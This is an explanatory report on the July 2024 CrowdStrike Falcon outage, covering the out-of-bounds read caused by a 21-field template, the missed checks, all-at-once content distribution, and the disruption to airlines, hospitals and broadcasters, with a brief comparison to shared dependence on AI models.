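# The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage as a precedent for correlated failure through shared dependencies

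## What happened on 19 July 2024, and what is a correlated failure?

On 19 July 2024 the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the security software that its customers run on their Windows computers. Computers that received it crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected computers at 8.5 million, less than one percent of all Windows machines. Within hours airlines had stopped flying, hospitals had put off appointments, shops could not take payments and a British news channel had gone off air. The cause was a mistake in a routine file, not an attack on CrowdStrike or its customers.

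The outage was a correlated failure, in which systems that look separate fail together, usually because they share something. These systems all ran the same program.

### CrowdStrike and the Falcon sensor

CrowdStrike, which started in 2011, sells companies and governments protection against intruders through a platform called Falcon. The Falcon sensor is an endpoint security agent, a program that runs on each of the customer's machines ("endpoints"), such as laptops, servers and airport check-in kiosks. It monitors which programs start and which files they write, change or delete, looks for behaviour typical of an attack, and blocks attacks.

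Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. Ordinary programs run outside the kernel, in user mode. If a word processor tries to read memory it isn't allowed to access, Windows closes it and everything else keeps running. According to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application".

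Security companies accept that risk for several reasons. A sensor in the kernel can see system-wide activity and start before malicious software that hides in the start-up process. It is also harder for an intruder with administrator rights to switch off. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* also cites speed, and gives the example of ransomware whose file encryption shows up only as memory traffic deep in the system, where a user-mode program could hardly inspect it. It notes that some bugs in user-mode security services can crash a machine too.

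Microsoft and CrowdStrike both sell security products that use the kernel, so neither is neutral about whether the benefits of kernel access justify the risks. But Microsoft says that those benefits come with a loss of resilience, and CrowdStrike says that it already works entirely from user mode on macOS and Linux and would do the same on Windows if Microsoft supplied the means. On this account, the need for kernel access comes more from how Windows is built than from the nature of security software.

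Attackers change their methods constantly, so the sensor needs new information about what to look for. CrowdStrike supplies it several times a day through content updates, which send new detection data to installed software without changing its code. The update that failed was meant to detect malicious use of "named pipes", which are channels through which Windows programs pass data to one another. It supplied one more data field than the sensor expected, and when the sensor tried to read the extra field, it read memory it should not have accessed.

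### The day in UTC

CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) gives the time of release as 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July. That was early afternoon in Sydney, just after 5 a.m. in London and just after midnight in New York. It was still the evening of 18 July on the American west coast, which is presumably why Microsoft's account dates the release to that day. CrowdStrike replaced the file with a corrected one at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after the release.

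A computer was at risk only if it ran Windows with version 7.11 or later of the sensor and downloaded the file during those 78 minutes. Macs and Linux machines do not use that file. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), computers that came online after 05:27 were also safe, such as an office laptop left switched off overnight.

Public confirmation that the outage was not an attack came more than four hours after the corrected file became available. At about 09:45 UTC George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's founder and chief executive, wrote on X, "This is not a security incident or cyberattack" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The same denial appears in Associated Press' *Cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike said an issue that has caused major disruptions* (2024), stamped 5:59 a.m., which would be 09:59 UTC if the stamp is in US Eastern time.

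The correction did little for machines that had already crashed, because the faulty file was saved on their disks. Windows loads the sensor early in start-up so that it can catch malware, so each time a machine restarted, the sensor read the faulty file and the machine crashed again. A machine could download the correction only if it stayed on long enough to reach the internet.

Some machines managed to download the corrected file before they crashed again. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) told customers to plug computers into a wired network before restarting, because a cable connects much faster than WiFi. Microsoft at one point reported that a machine might need as many as 15 restarts. If restarting didn't work, someone had to go to the computer, start it in a stripped-down repair mode and delete the faulty file by hand. CSA Singapore's *CrowdStrike System Outage* (2024)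 passed on instructions to users there that began with starting the computer in this mode. If the disk was encrypted, the person doing the repair might also need a recovery key.

### Four industries on one morning

Delta Air Lines paused flying while its systems were offline. *An update to Delta customers from CEO Ed Bastian* reports more than 3,500 cancelled flights by the end of Saturday. DW's *Global cyber outage blamed on security software update* reports that American Airlines, which blamed the same "technical issue with a vendor", told customers it had resumed operations by 09:00 UTC.

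The American public radio reporter Bobby Allyn told listeners that morning, in *Major Microsoft outage disrupts flights and banking around the world*, that English hospitals had delayed appointments because staff could not get into their computer systems. Allyn was less specific about banking, saying that several unnamed banks had reported problems and that merchants around the world could not process payments.

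The outage at the broadcaster Sky News illustrates the timing best. TVBEurope's *Sky News UK among global broadcasters hit by IT outage* reports that trouble began around 5 a.m. British time (04:00 UTC), roughly when CrowdStrike released the file. The channel switched to documentaries at 06:00 UTC and went off air about an hour later, well after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file. It came back at 07:50 UTC without graphics or autocue, dropped out again after a short bulletin, and resumed at 08:00 UTC.

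An airline, a hospital and a television channel with little connection to one another were disrupted on the same morning because they or their suppliers had received the same file from CrowdStrike.

### The other outage

Some of the failures that day had a different cause. Part of Microsoft's cloud computing service, Azure, failed in its Central US region at 21:56 UTC on 18 July, about six hours before CrowdStrike's release, and did not recover until 12:15 UTC on the 19th. The two outages overlapped for about eight hours. Mike Hicks, in *Unpacking the CrowdStrike Update, Azure Outage, & More*, written for the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, traces the Azure failure to a configuration change that disrupted the connections between storage and computing machines. The failure disrupted services including Microsoft 365 and mainly affected customers who relied on that one region.

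Early reports confused the CrowdStrike outage with a separate Microsoft Azure outage. The mistake was easy to make because the crashed computers all ran Windows, and some of the crashed servers were in the region where Azure was failing. The headline on Allyn's report blamed Microsoft, although the report itself named CrowdStrike. A stranded passenger in Vermont told Allyn's colleague that airport staff had described "a nationwide outage with Microsoft".

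Hicks distinguishes the Azure outage from the CrowdStrike outage by where the traffic stopped. In the Azure outage, data was lost at the entrance to one region. In the CrowdStrike outage, internet routes looked normal in many regions at once, but the servers they led to did not answer or returned errors. That pattern ruled out the network as the cause and pointed to the servers themselves. Two simultaneous failures can be a coincidence, and mistaking a coincidence for a common cause leads people to repair the wrong thing.

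### What makes a failure correlated

A shared dependency is a component, supplier or service on which many otherwise separate organisations rely. Falcon was one, and so was Azure's Central US region. Correlated failures are failures that occur together more often than they would if each were independent of the rest. In symbols, if A and B are the events "system A is down" and "system B is down", the failures are positively correlated when

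$$P(A \text{ and } B) > P(A) \times P(B).$$

Suppose that each of 1,000 hospitals loses its computers on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, an average of one hospital is down per day, and any given pair is down together on one day in a million. Now suppose that half of each hospital's outages come from a supplier that all 1,000 share. Each hospital still loses one day in a thousand, and the average is still one hospital per day. But any given pair is now down together on about one day in 2,000, which is 500 times as often, and when the supplier fails, all the hospitals are down and none can take another's patients. A hospital that counted only its own outages could not tell these two cases apart.

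There are two ways in which a shared dependency can produce this bunching, and the outage contained both.

In a common-cause failure, one event disables many systems directly. The International Atomic Energy Agency's definition, reproduced in Fraunhofer's *Common Cause Failure*, covers any case in which one event or cause makes at least two systems or parts fail. Engineers worry about this chiefly because a backup is useless if whatever disables the original disables the backup too. The crash of the 8.5 million computers was a common-cause failure. If a company's backup server ran the same sensor and was online during the same 78 minutes, it crashed along with the main server. In computer security, the term usually implies an attacker. Columbia SIPA (2023), in slides on systemic cyber risk, describes the common-cause type as a weakness in common software or hardware that someone exploits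 across many firms. The outage also came from a flaw in common software, but no attacker was involved.

A cascading failure spreads from one system to another that depends on it. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, give the example of an electrical substation that supplies a water company's pumps. Households depend directly on the pumps and indirectly on the substation, so a fault at the substation can leave them without water even when the pipes are intact.

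Delta's passengers were in the same position as those households. They did not run Falcon, but they were stuck because the airline could not match crews to aircraft. According to Bastian, a crew-tracking tool could not keep up with the number of changes the shutdown caused. Restoring the computers did not clear that backlog. CBS News (2024) reported that Delta was still having trouble with its crew software on the following Monday, when most other airlines had largely recovered.

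Both kinds of failure can occur in the same industry. A hospital with Falcon on its own computers would have suffered a common-cause failure. A hospital that didn't use Falcon, and had perhaps never heard of CrowdStrike, would have suffered a cascading failure if it could not reach an outside supplier's crashed booking system.

The size of a shared dependency is hard to judge from the number of machines. Fewer than one in a hundred Windows computers crashed, but the disruption was widespread, which Microsoft attributed to CrowdStrike's use by enterprises that run many critical services. Aggregate exposure, the total harm across all users if one shared dependency failed, would have captured this. It has to include people downstream, who don't appear on a supplier's customer list.

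The general danger was known before the outage. *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (Welburn and Strong, 2021) had described risk that spreads across interdependent systems as a critical problem that still needed study. An article in Just Security called the outage "both predictable and predicted", citing a January 2024 report from a study led by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. That report had warned that technical and human errors could set off a cascading event just as an attack could. But a general warning is not an estimate of the risk from Falcon in particular, and the Carnegie Endowment writes of risk concentrated in "an unknown number of possible failure points". So one question is what the outage shows about exposure that nobody had measured.

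The other question is whether a change to a widely used AI model could spread in the same way. AI services can go offline like any others. On 13 July 2024, six days before the CrowdStrike outage, an automated clean-up at Microsoft deleted resources that its Azure OpenAI service needed to run, and Hicks links that failure to an outage the same day at Grammarly, a writing assistant. A model update, by contrast, is any change by a provider that alters how its AI behaves for users, whether in the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its instructions, the system that serves it or the surrounding product. After a bad update, there may be no blue screen, and the model might keep running but give worse answers to every organisation that relies on it. It could be some time before any of them noticed that the others had the same problem.

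## How did one configuration file crash 8.5 million computers?

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, published on 6 August 2024, traces the crashes to a mismatch between two parts of the Falcon sensor. One part listed 21 pieces of information for a certain kind of detection rule, but another supplied only 20. The mismatch had been on customers' computers since February but did no harm until 19 July, when a rule first used the 21st piece.

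Most of this account comes from CrowdStrike itself, though Microsoft has confirmed part of it. Microsoft examined crash reports and found that CrowdStrike's driver, the part of the sensor that runs in the kernel, had read memory outside its bounds after opening the faulty file. Microsoft did not determine how the file led to the bad read. The evidence for that, and for what CrowdStrike tested beforehand, is the company's own documents and the sworn testimony of Adam Meyers, one of its senior vice presidents, to a congressional subcommittee. The transcript is the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025).

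### How a detection rule reaches a computer

CrowdStrike can change what Falcon does on a computer by releasing a new version of the sensor, with new program code, or by sending new detection rules in a content update, which it calls Rapid Response Content. Meyers testified that CrowdStrike sent 10 to 12 content updates a day. It released new sensor versions much less often.

The rules have to fit the code. A template type is like a blank form. It lists the fields that one kind of rule can use, and CrowdStrike's programmers build it into the sensor. A detection engineer writes a rule, called a template instance, by filling each field with a pattern to look for. CrowdStrike sends the rules to customers in channel files. Channel File 291 held the rules about named pipes.

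Two programs then process the rules. The Content Validator runs at CrowdStrike and checks the rules before they go out. The Content Interpreter runs on the customer's computer as part of the sensor. When a program creates a named pipe, Windows notifies the sensor, which collects details of the event that CrowdStrike calls "inputs". The Content Interpreter then compares these inputs with the patterns in the rules.

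A pattern can be narrow, such as one exact name, or it can be a wildcard, which matches anything. Engineers use a wildcard when a field's value doesn't matter.

### The 21st field

CrowdStrike introduced the template type for named pipes in version 7.11 of the sensor, which it released on 28 February 2024. A definitions file gave the template type 21 fields, but the code that collected the details of each event supplied only 20.

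In simplified form (CrowdStrike's real code is different), the comparison went like this:

```
inputs = [input_1, input_2, ..., input_20]   # supplied by the sensor code

for each rule in channel_file_291:
    for field = 1 to 21:                     # declared by the template type
        if rule.pattern[field] is a wildcard:
            go on to the next field          # anything matches, so read nothing
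        text = inputs[field]                 # field 21 is past the end of the list
        if text does not fit rule.pattern[field]:
            go on to the next rule           # this rule does not apply
```

CrowdStrike sent out four rules of this type in March and April. All of them had a wildcard in field 21, so the code that reads an input never ran for that field. On 19 July it sent two more, one of which had a specific pattern in field 21. The next time Windows reported a named pipe, the Content Interpreter tried to read the 21st item from a list of 20.

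The interpreter is written in C++, which does not stop a program from reading past the end of an array. An array is a row of adjacent slots in memory, and the program finds slot 21 by counting from the start, even if the row has only 20 slots. In the crash that CrowdStrike analyzed, each of the 20 slots held the address of a piece of text, but the next place in memory held an unrelated number. The sensor treated that number as an address and tried to read from it. The address did not point to valid memory, so Windows halted the machine.

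Just before the read that caused the crash, the code checked whether the address was zero, which usually marks an empty slot. The stray number was not zero, so it passed. CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to recover from errors in bad content, but it could not recover from this one. According to Windows' description of the crash, ordinary error-handling code gives no protection against it. One more line in the loop, to reject any rule that refers to a field beyond the last input, would have helped. CrowdStrike added such a check on 25 July.

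CrowdStrike's lasting repair was to make the sensor supply a 21st input, which suggests that the mistake was in the sensor's code and that the rule in the configuration file was reasonable. A rule provides patterns to compare with inputs, not the inputs themselves, and the rule of 19 July used a field that existed according to CrowdStrike's own definitions. The on-screen form engineers use to write rules takes its layout from the same definitions file, so it presumably showed 21 boxes. CrowdStrike's shorter accounts make the file sound at fault. According to its *Executive Summary* (2024), the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21, and Meyers compared the rule to a chess piece moved to a square that isn't on the board. One congressman at the hearing called the mistake a "fat finger", but CrowdStrike's analysis describes no typing error.

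### Why the checks missed it

The mismatch could have come to light at six points before the crash.

The first chance to catch the mismatch came when CrowdStrike compiled the sensor, turning its source code into a runnable program. Both input counts were fixed by then, but nothing in the process compared them. CrowdStrike wrote a check for this on the day of the outage and had it in use by 27 July. It found no other template type with the wrong number of inputs on any operating system.

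CrowdStrike then tested the new template type by hand and ran 12 automated test cases on every supported version of Windows. These were mainly meant to show that data flowed through correctly and that the sensor raised an alert when it should. CrowdStrike had chosen the contents of the test channel file by hand, and every rule in the file had a wildcard in field 21.

The sensor also went through Microsoft's driver certification programme. CrowdStrike ran those tests with the newest channel files available at the time, months before the July file existed. The certificate covers a sensor release, so CrowdStrike did not have to repeat the tests when it released new content.

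On 5 March CrowdStrike ran a stress test to measure how much the template type slowed computers down and how many detections it produced. The test used a rule that matched any possible value. This was a sensible way to load the sensor heavily, but the sensor doesn't need to read field 21 to apply a rule that accepts anything.

The Content Validator checked the July rules, but it assumed 21 inputs, so a rule that used field 21 passed. Meyers said the update "tested as clean or good". The validator checked the form of each rule without running it. The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering* mainly criticizes CrowdStrike for relying on the validator instead of testing updates on actual computers. That criticism seems right. Windows programs use named pipes all the time, so any Windows machine with version 7.11 or later would probably have crashed within moments of loading the file.

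Finally, CrowdStrike lists the earlier deployments among its reasons for trusting the update, along with the March test and the validator. It had sent around 1,500 content updates since releasing version 7.11, at 10 to 12 a day, and thousands more before that. But only four earlier rules used the new template type, and none of them had a real pattern in field 21, so no earlier deployment had tested that case.

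CrowdStrike's checks were far from independent. Five independent checks that each miss one fault in ten would all miss the same fault only once in 100,000 times. But the wildcard in field 21 explains why the automated tests, the stress test and the earlier deployments all missed the fault, and the definitions file explains why the validator did. Once those two things were in place, most of the checks were bound to miss the fault together, which makes the checks themselves an example of correlated failure. The analysis therefore supports a less flattering reading than Meyers's "perfect storm", which suggests that several unlikely things went wrong at once by chance.

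When Carlos Gimenez, a member of the subcommittee, asked whether anyone had gone outside CrowdStrike's procedures, Meyers said no. The committee also asked CrowdStrike about a Semafor article in which almost two dozen former employees accused the company of putting speed ahead of quality. CrowdStrike denied that a lack of quality control had caused the outage. Whether or not the former employees were right, haste isn't needed to explain the failure, because the normal procedure, followed in full, let the file through.

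### Sent to everyone at once

CrowdStrike was much more careful with sensor versions. It installed each new version on its own computers first, then gave it to early adopters, then offered it to all customers. Customers could set different machines to run the latest version or either of the two before it. A bank could try a new version on a few office laptops while its payment servers stayed two versions behind.

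None of these controls applied to content updates. Meyers said that CrowdStrike had "distributed [them] to all customers in one session", and customers had no setting to delay them. The bank's payment servers would have received the 19 July file at the same time as its laptops. Running two versions behind would have protected them only if that meant a version older than 7.11, which was by then almost five months old. CrowdStrike's preliminary review correctly points out that customers have "complete control over the deployment of the sensor", but that control may have led careful customers to think they controlled more than they did.

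CrowdStrike sent content this way because attackers change their methods quickly, sometimes minute by minute according to Meyers, and what it learns from an attack on one customer can protect the rest. In his written statement, Meyers compares this to immunity in public health. The faster an update reaches everyone, the fewer customers an attacker can hit with the same method, but a faulty update spreads just as fast.

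It isn't clear how urgent the update of 19 July was. The day after the outage, CrowdStrike said the update targeted newly observed pipes used in cyberattacks by common tools for controlling computers after a break-in. Four days later, in its preliminary review, the company said the update was meant to gather data on "possible novel threat techniques". If the later description is more accurate, delaying the update by a few hours would have done customers very little harm.

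CrowdStrike's security measures make it hard for an attacker to plant a false file. According to CrowdStrike, the sensor confirms that it is talking to a genuine CrowdStrike server and checks each channel file against a digital fingerprint to make sure nobody has altered it. These measures didn't stop the file of 19 July, and weren't meant to, because it was genuine and had arrived intact.

The damage lasted because the sensor loads early in the start-up process, so a computer could crash again before it had downloaded the corrected file. Microsoft found that CrowdStrike loads four driver modules, one of which has a special signature that lets security software start before most other programs.

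### Was it code?

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis states that "Rapid Response Content is configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver," and the company insists on this point in other documents too. The clarification was needed partly because channel files have names ending in ".sys", as Windows drivers do.

"Configuration" is a fair description of the channel file. CrowdStrike describes the faulty part of the interpreter as a fixed series of text-matching steps. A channel file cannot add new kinds of step, claim more memory or do general arithmetic. These limits matter when judging whether an attacker could exploit the bug. The bug made the sensor read from the wrong place in memory but did not allow anything to be written there, and the sensor used what it read only as text to compare with a pattern. CrowdStrike concluded that an intruder could not have used the bug to take over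 a computer, and says that outside reviewers also examined the question.

The distinction between code and configuration matters much less if the worry is an accident. Channel File 291 supplied the number that sent the sensor to the 21st slot. The file contained no instructions for the processor, but it determined which memory the processor tried to read, and that was enough to crash Windows. CIRCL's *Learning from the Recent Windows/Falcon Sensor Outage*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, blames the kernel driver that used the file, not the file itself. But if a driver can be safe with one file and crash with the next, CrowdStrike needed to test each new file with the driver.

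Usage also supports a wider definition of software. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) defines software to include programs, their documentation and associated data such as configuration files. Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, argued that CrowdStrike owed its customers rigorous checks on any update, "even if it is P-code" (instructions that another program interprets).

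The distinction between code and content was harmful because CrowdStrike based its release procedures on it. Meyers testified that the company had not treated content updates as code "because they were strictly configuration information". It released code in stages and let customers hold it back, but it sent content to every customer 10 to 12 times a day, relying on a validator to catch errors. Content updates therefore received less care, although both kinds of update ended up in the same kernel and could crash it in the same way. Since the outage, CrowdStrike has handled content as code.

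### What set the scale

The outage as it happened required a latent defect (the missing input and the missing bounds check), a trigger (the rule that used field 21) and a method of distribution that reached every customer at once. These three factors did not contribute equally to its size.

The trigger matters least, because field 21 was meant to be used. If the detection engineer had left a wildcard in it on 19 July, the defect would have stayed in the sensor until another engineer used the field and set it off.

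The defect explains why a computer crashed, but not why 8.5 million did. Large programs contain mistakes, and some get through testing. Bernardi and colleagues, who favour mathematical proof as a supplement to testing, quote a White House report that calls testing "a necessary but insufficient step". This particular mistake would have been easy to rule out by comparing two numbers, which is a good reason to hold CrowdStrike responsible for it. But a company that sends thousands of updates could still make another.

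Similar crashes had been reported on Linux machines running Falcon, though they spread differently. Neowin's *CrowdStrike broke Debian and Rocky Linux months ago but no one noticed* reports that in April 2024 a CrowdStrike update crashed all of a civic technology lab's Debian Linux servers at the same time and that they would not restart. It's FOSS traces this report to a single Hacker News user, so it is weak evidence by itself. There is better evidence that Debian machines with Falcon were crashing that month. In *Bug#1069642* (Blank, 2024), users reported kernel panics, the Linux counterpart of the blue screen, after 20 April. One wrote that every machine at work ran Falcon and that a computer at home had no such problem. Blank closed the report and told users not to come back with machines in that state. The exchange does not show whether CrowdStrike's update or a new version of Debian's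 kernel caused the crashes.

The Rocky Linux case is clearer. It's FOSS reports that servers with Falcon began to freeze in May 2024 after their owners upgraded to Rocky Linux 9.4. Red Hat, whose closely related system had the same problem, lists the sensor together with two particular kernel versions, and the crash record includes Linux's own code for checking small programs before loading them into the kernel, so CrowdStrike may not be solely to blame. Each owner decided when to upgrade, so the crashes came at different times, and people who had run into the problem could warn others on a forum and pass on a fix.

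*Kernel Panics Caused by CrowdStrike Falcon Sensor on Rocky Linux* (Simpson, 2025) traces a later set of crashes to memory corruption by one of Falcon's kernel modules. Falcon has therefore crashed computers both before and after 19 July 2024 without causing a comparable outage.

The method of distribution looks like the main reason for the difference. Suppose that a bad update crashes a share $q$ of the computers that receive it, and that the company first tries it on a ring of $n$ computers. If the computers crash or survive independently of one another, the chance that the whole ring survives and the fault goes unnoticed is

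$$(1-q)^n.$$

If a faulty file would crash half of all computers, a test ring of ten has about one chance in 1,000 of missing the fault. If it would crash one computer in 10,000, the same ring will almost certainly miss the fault, but a release to 8.5 million computers would crash only about 850. A small trial is therefore most likely to catch the faults that can crash the most computers at once. On 19 July, the share of computers that would crash was close to 100%. Meyers agreed that the file affected any Windows computer that was online at the time with the relevant version of the sensor.

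CrowdStrike released the file without a staged rollout and withdrew it 78 minutes later. If it had first run the file on its own computers for two hours, the outage would very likely have affected only its own staff. A trial this short would have been enough because a crash is immediate and obvious. It could not be relied on to catch a fault that took days to appear or that nobody recognised as a fault.

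The other possible explanation is that the sensor ran in the kernel. Microsoft recommends that security companies keep only a small part of a sensor there, to collect data and block attacks, and do the rest, including reading new content, in user mode. With that design, the same bad read would have stopped one program and left Windows running. Meyers objected that things can crash in user mode too, but agreed with Swalwell that the crash would then affect only the application. A user-mode design would have made the failure far milder on each computer, but millions of machines could still have lost some of their protection at the same moment, because the number that failed together depended on how the file was distributed. Microsoft, which has its own interest in where the blame falls, likewise says that a memory error like this one can lead to widespread outages "when not combined with safe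 deployment practices".

Those practices were not new. Swalwell reminded the hearing that a faulty update from the security company Symantec had also caused blue screens in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates in increments, adding a way to restore computers automatically to a working state, and taking code out of the kernel. Meyers did not believe that treating content as code was an industry standard even in 2024. Both may well be right, since a precaution can be well known without being standard. But CrowdStrike was already releasing its own sensor versions in stages, so it did not need Symantec's example.

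## How much harm did the outage do, and why did it outlast the fix?

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but Delta Air Lines did not return to normal until 25 July, six days later. Most of the harm came after the fix, because many computers still needed repair by hand, and airlines whose computers were repaired still had to get their pilots back to where their planes were.

Nobody has added up all the harm. The available figures cover affected computers, flights, financial losses or hospital services, and some come from companies with a commercial or legal interest in the estimates.

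### Computers and flights

Almost everyone quotes Microsoft's figure of 8.5 million affected computers. David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, published it as a current estimate on 20 July, one day after the crashes, without a method or a margin of error. TechTarget's *Microsoft: Faulty CrowdStrike update affected 8.5M devices* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike gave the same number on LinkedIn that weekend. CrowdStrike may have repeated Microsoft's figure rather than made its own count, so its post may not be independent confirmation.

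The number of computers affected could be higher or lower than Microsoft's figure of 8.5 million. In a technical post a week later, Microsoft noted that the machines that had generated crash reports were a subset of those in the figure. It must therefore have added something to the reports, perhaps by scaling them up, so 8.5 million is not necessarily a minimum.

Airlines cancelled 5,078 flights worldwide on 19 July, or 4.6% of those scheduled. This number is firmer because it is fairly easy to check whether a scheduled flight left. But it includes flights that airlines would have cancelled anyway, for bad weather or a mechanical fault, and leaves out delayed flights. It also covers only one day. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, a little over 1,200 of them on 19 July, so the worldwide figure leaves out most of the disruption at the airline hit hardest.

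Countries that relied less on foreign technology seem to have suffered less, which fits a failure through a shared dependency. In China, which has tried to become self-sufficient in computing, airlines and banks had no trouble, but some foreign companies' offices and luxury hotels did. Russia and Iran, where sanctions restrict the use of American technology, reported no disruption. A manual fallback also helped at Charleroi airport near Brussels, where staff checked passengers in by hand until other software took over, and delays were minimal.

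### Estimates in dollars and pounds

Parametrix, a company that insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft, lost about $5.4 billion. Kovrr, which sells estimates of cyber risk, put the cost to the British economy at between £1.7 billion and £2.3 billion (about $2.2 billion to $3 billion). Neither figure is a total of losses that companies had reported. Both firms also sell services that look more valuable when outages look more expensive, so an outside check on their estimates would be useful.

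Delta's losses provide one such check. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, put them at $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in extra expenses, partly offset by $50 million saved on fuel. The net loss of about $500 million is 9% of Parametrix's total. That share seems plausible for the hardest-hit American airline, so Parametrix's total is at least not absurd. But Delta is suing to recover its losses and has no reason to understate them, and one company's losses are weak evidence about the other 498.

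Parametrix also estimated that insurance would cover $540 million to $1.08 billion of the $5.4 billion. Those figures are exactly 10% and 20% of the total, which suggests that Parametrix applied round percentages to its own estimate rather than adding up individual policies. If so, any error in the total would produce a proportional error in the insured amount.

Some estimates of the worldwide damage run to tens of billions of dollars. The Parametrix and Kovrr figures add up to about $8 billion, with some overlap where large American companies operate in Britain. Even a $20 billion total would require about $12 billion more in losses from smaller American companies and the rest of the world. That is possible, but these two estimates don't show it.

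Company totals also leave out most of what individuals lost. They would include hotel rooms the company paid for, but not a missed funeral or two nights on an airport floor. Delta barred children from travelling alone through 23 July, and some families learned of this only when staff turned their child away. Thousands of travellers spent the night in Atlanta's airport.

### Hospitals

The most detailed evidence on hospitals comes from *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025). Researchers at the University of California San Diego could collect it because they were already scanning hospital networks for signs of ransomware. The study covers about two weeks on either side of 19 July 2024, and all the hospitals in it ran Epic, a widely used American system for patient records.

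Every three hours, the researchers probed each hospital's public internet addresses and counted how many responded. They recorded a disruption if the count differed from that hospital's average over the previous two weeks by at least two standard deviations. Every two and a half hours, they also contacted the hospitals' FHIR endpoints, internet addresses where other programs can request health data in a standard format, and noted which did not respond.

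Of 2,232 hospitals with available data, 759 (34%) showed a disruption immediately after the update. The address probes alone identified 460 of these, the endpoint checks alone identified 206, and both methods identified 93.

The overlap is surprisingly small. If the two methods had flagged hospitals independently, about 74 would have appeared on both lists. The address probes flagged 31% of the hospitals whose endpoints had failed and 24% of the rest, so a failure found by one method was only a weak sign that the other would find one too. This is probably because the methods cover different equipment, but it still means that neither count gives much support to the other.

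The evidence from the endpoints is more convincing than that from the address probes. Tully and colleagues recorded an average of six endpoint failures a day before the outage, 128 on 19 July and about ten a day afterwards, a jump that is very unlikely to be chance. For the address probes, some hospitals would cross a threshold of two standard deviations on an ordinary day, so part of that count may be normal variation.

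The scans also could not show why a system had stopped responding. Azure's Central US region was down for part of the same night, so some hospitals may have lost services because of that outage, the faulty CrowdStrike update, or both. The paper appropriately describes the disruptions only as "coinciding with" the update.

Four researchers then tried to work out what each of the 1,098 disrupted services did by visiting the websites, searching for descriptions and reading the code behind login pages. They classed 239 services (22%) as patient-facing, including access to health records and scans, fetal monitoring, and secure document transfer for patients moving between hospitals. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff rotas and networked printers, and 58 supported research. The other 631 either had no bearing on care, such as a donation page, or could not be identified. The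 total of nearly 1,100 therefore overstates the disruption to care, although some of the unidentified services may have mattered.

Most of the disruptions were short. The paper reports that 321 services (58%) recovered within six hours and 43 (8%) were down for more than 48. These percentages imply a total of about 553, the number of hospitals that the address probes flagged, so the figures probably refer to hospitals. The median downtime was 5.1 hours for the organisations whose endpoints failed.

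The study could also easily have missed serious disruption. Its scans could not reliably detect services behind a firewall or in the cloud, and a computer on a ward does not normally answer probes from the public internet. Healthcare Brew reports that 45,000 computers crashed at Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, and that its staff switched to paper records. A scan from outside could find the group's public services working again while nurses were still using paper. The sample also included only hospitals that used Epic, so the 34% can't be generalized to all American hospitals.

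None of this shows how many patients came to harm. The study used no patient records and did not count deaths, delayed treatments or medication errors. Earlier research links the sudden loss of clinical computers to a higher risk of error, and Tully and colleagues say that 239 of the outages may have had direct implications for patient safety. But they acknowledge a lack of outcome data that would apply across hospitals. The network data would look the same whether a doctor who could not open a scan waited an hour with no ill effect or made a worse decision.

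### Repairing computers one at a time

Deleting the faulty file by hand was easy for anyone who could get to the machine, but doing it tens of thousands of times was hard. If each of Mass General Brigham's 45,000 computers had needed 15 minutes of someone's attention, the work would have taken 11,250 hours, or about 56 hours without a break for a team of 200. Some machines would have recovered by themselves after a few restarts, but others were in locked rooms, on ceilings behind airport screens or in employees' homes.

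IT departments usually avoid this work by managing computers over the network. But the usual tools for that need Windows to be running, and Windows was crashing before they could act.

Disk encryption made the repair slower. Many companies use BitLocker, the encryption built into Windows, so that a thief can't read what is on a stolen laptop. Starting an encrypted computer in repair mode can require someone to type in a 48-digit recovery key, which is different for every machine. For employees working from home, the IT department first had to send each person the key for their computer.

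Some organisations couldn't get at the keys because they had stored them on servers that had also crashed. They had to repair the server before they could get the keys to repair their laptops. If the server's own disk was encrypted and its key was on another crashed server, they had to find some other way in. The same file had disabled both the computers and the means of repairing them, which made this a common-cause failure too. A copy of the keys on paper, or on a machine without Falcon, would have kept them accessible.

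Microsoft and CrowdStrike offered help with repairs over the weekend. On Saturday Microsoft released a free tool that started a crashed computer from a USB stick and helped to repair it. For computers that could not use a USB stick, Microsoft described how to start them over a local network, and as a last resort suggested wiping the machine and reinstalling everything. It also recommended restoring a backup from before 18 July where there was one, although this would lose anything saved since. According to TechTarget, CrowdStrike published a procedure for organisations that could not reach their BitLocker keys, and was preparing a faster repair method for customers who opted in. These measures made each repair quicker, but many machines still needed someone there with the USB stick.

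CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. It said the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the count was close to normal by 29 July.

Recovery may have been less complete than the 97% figure suggests. If the figure covered only the 8.5 million computers that crashed, up to 255,000 were still offline after five days. If it covered every Windows computer with Falcon, including those that never crashed, the 3% still offline was a larger number of machines and a larger share of those that had crashed. An online sensor also shows only that a computer has started and connected, not that the business using it is back to normal.

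### Why Delta took longer than its rivals

Delta's crew-tracking software was back online by about 11 a.m. on 19 July, according to Rahul Samant, the airline's chief information officer. Delta needed another six days to return to normal.

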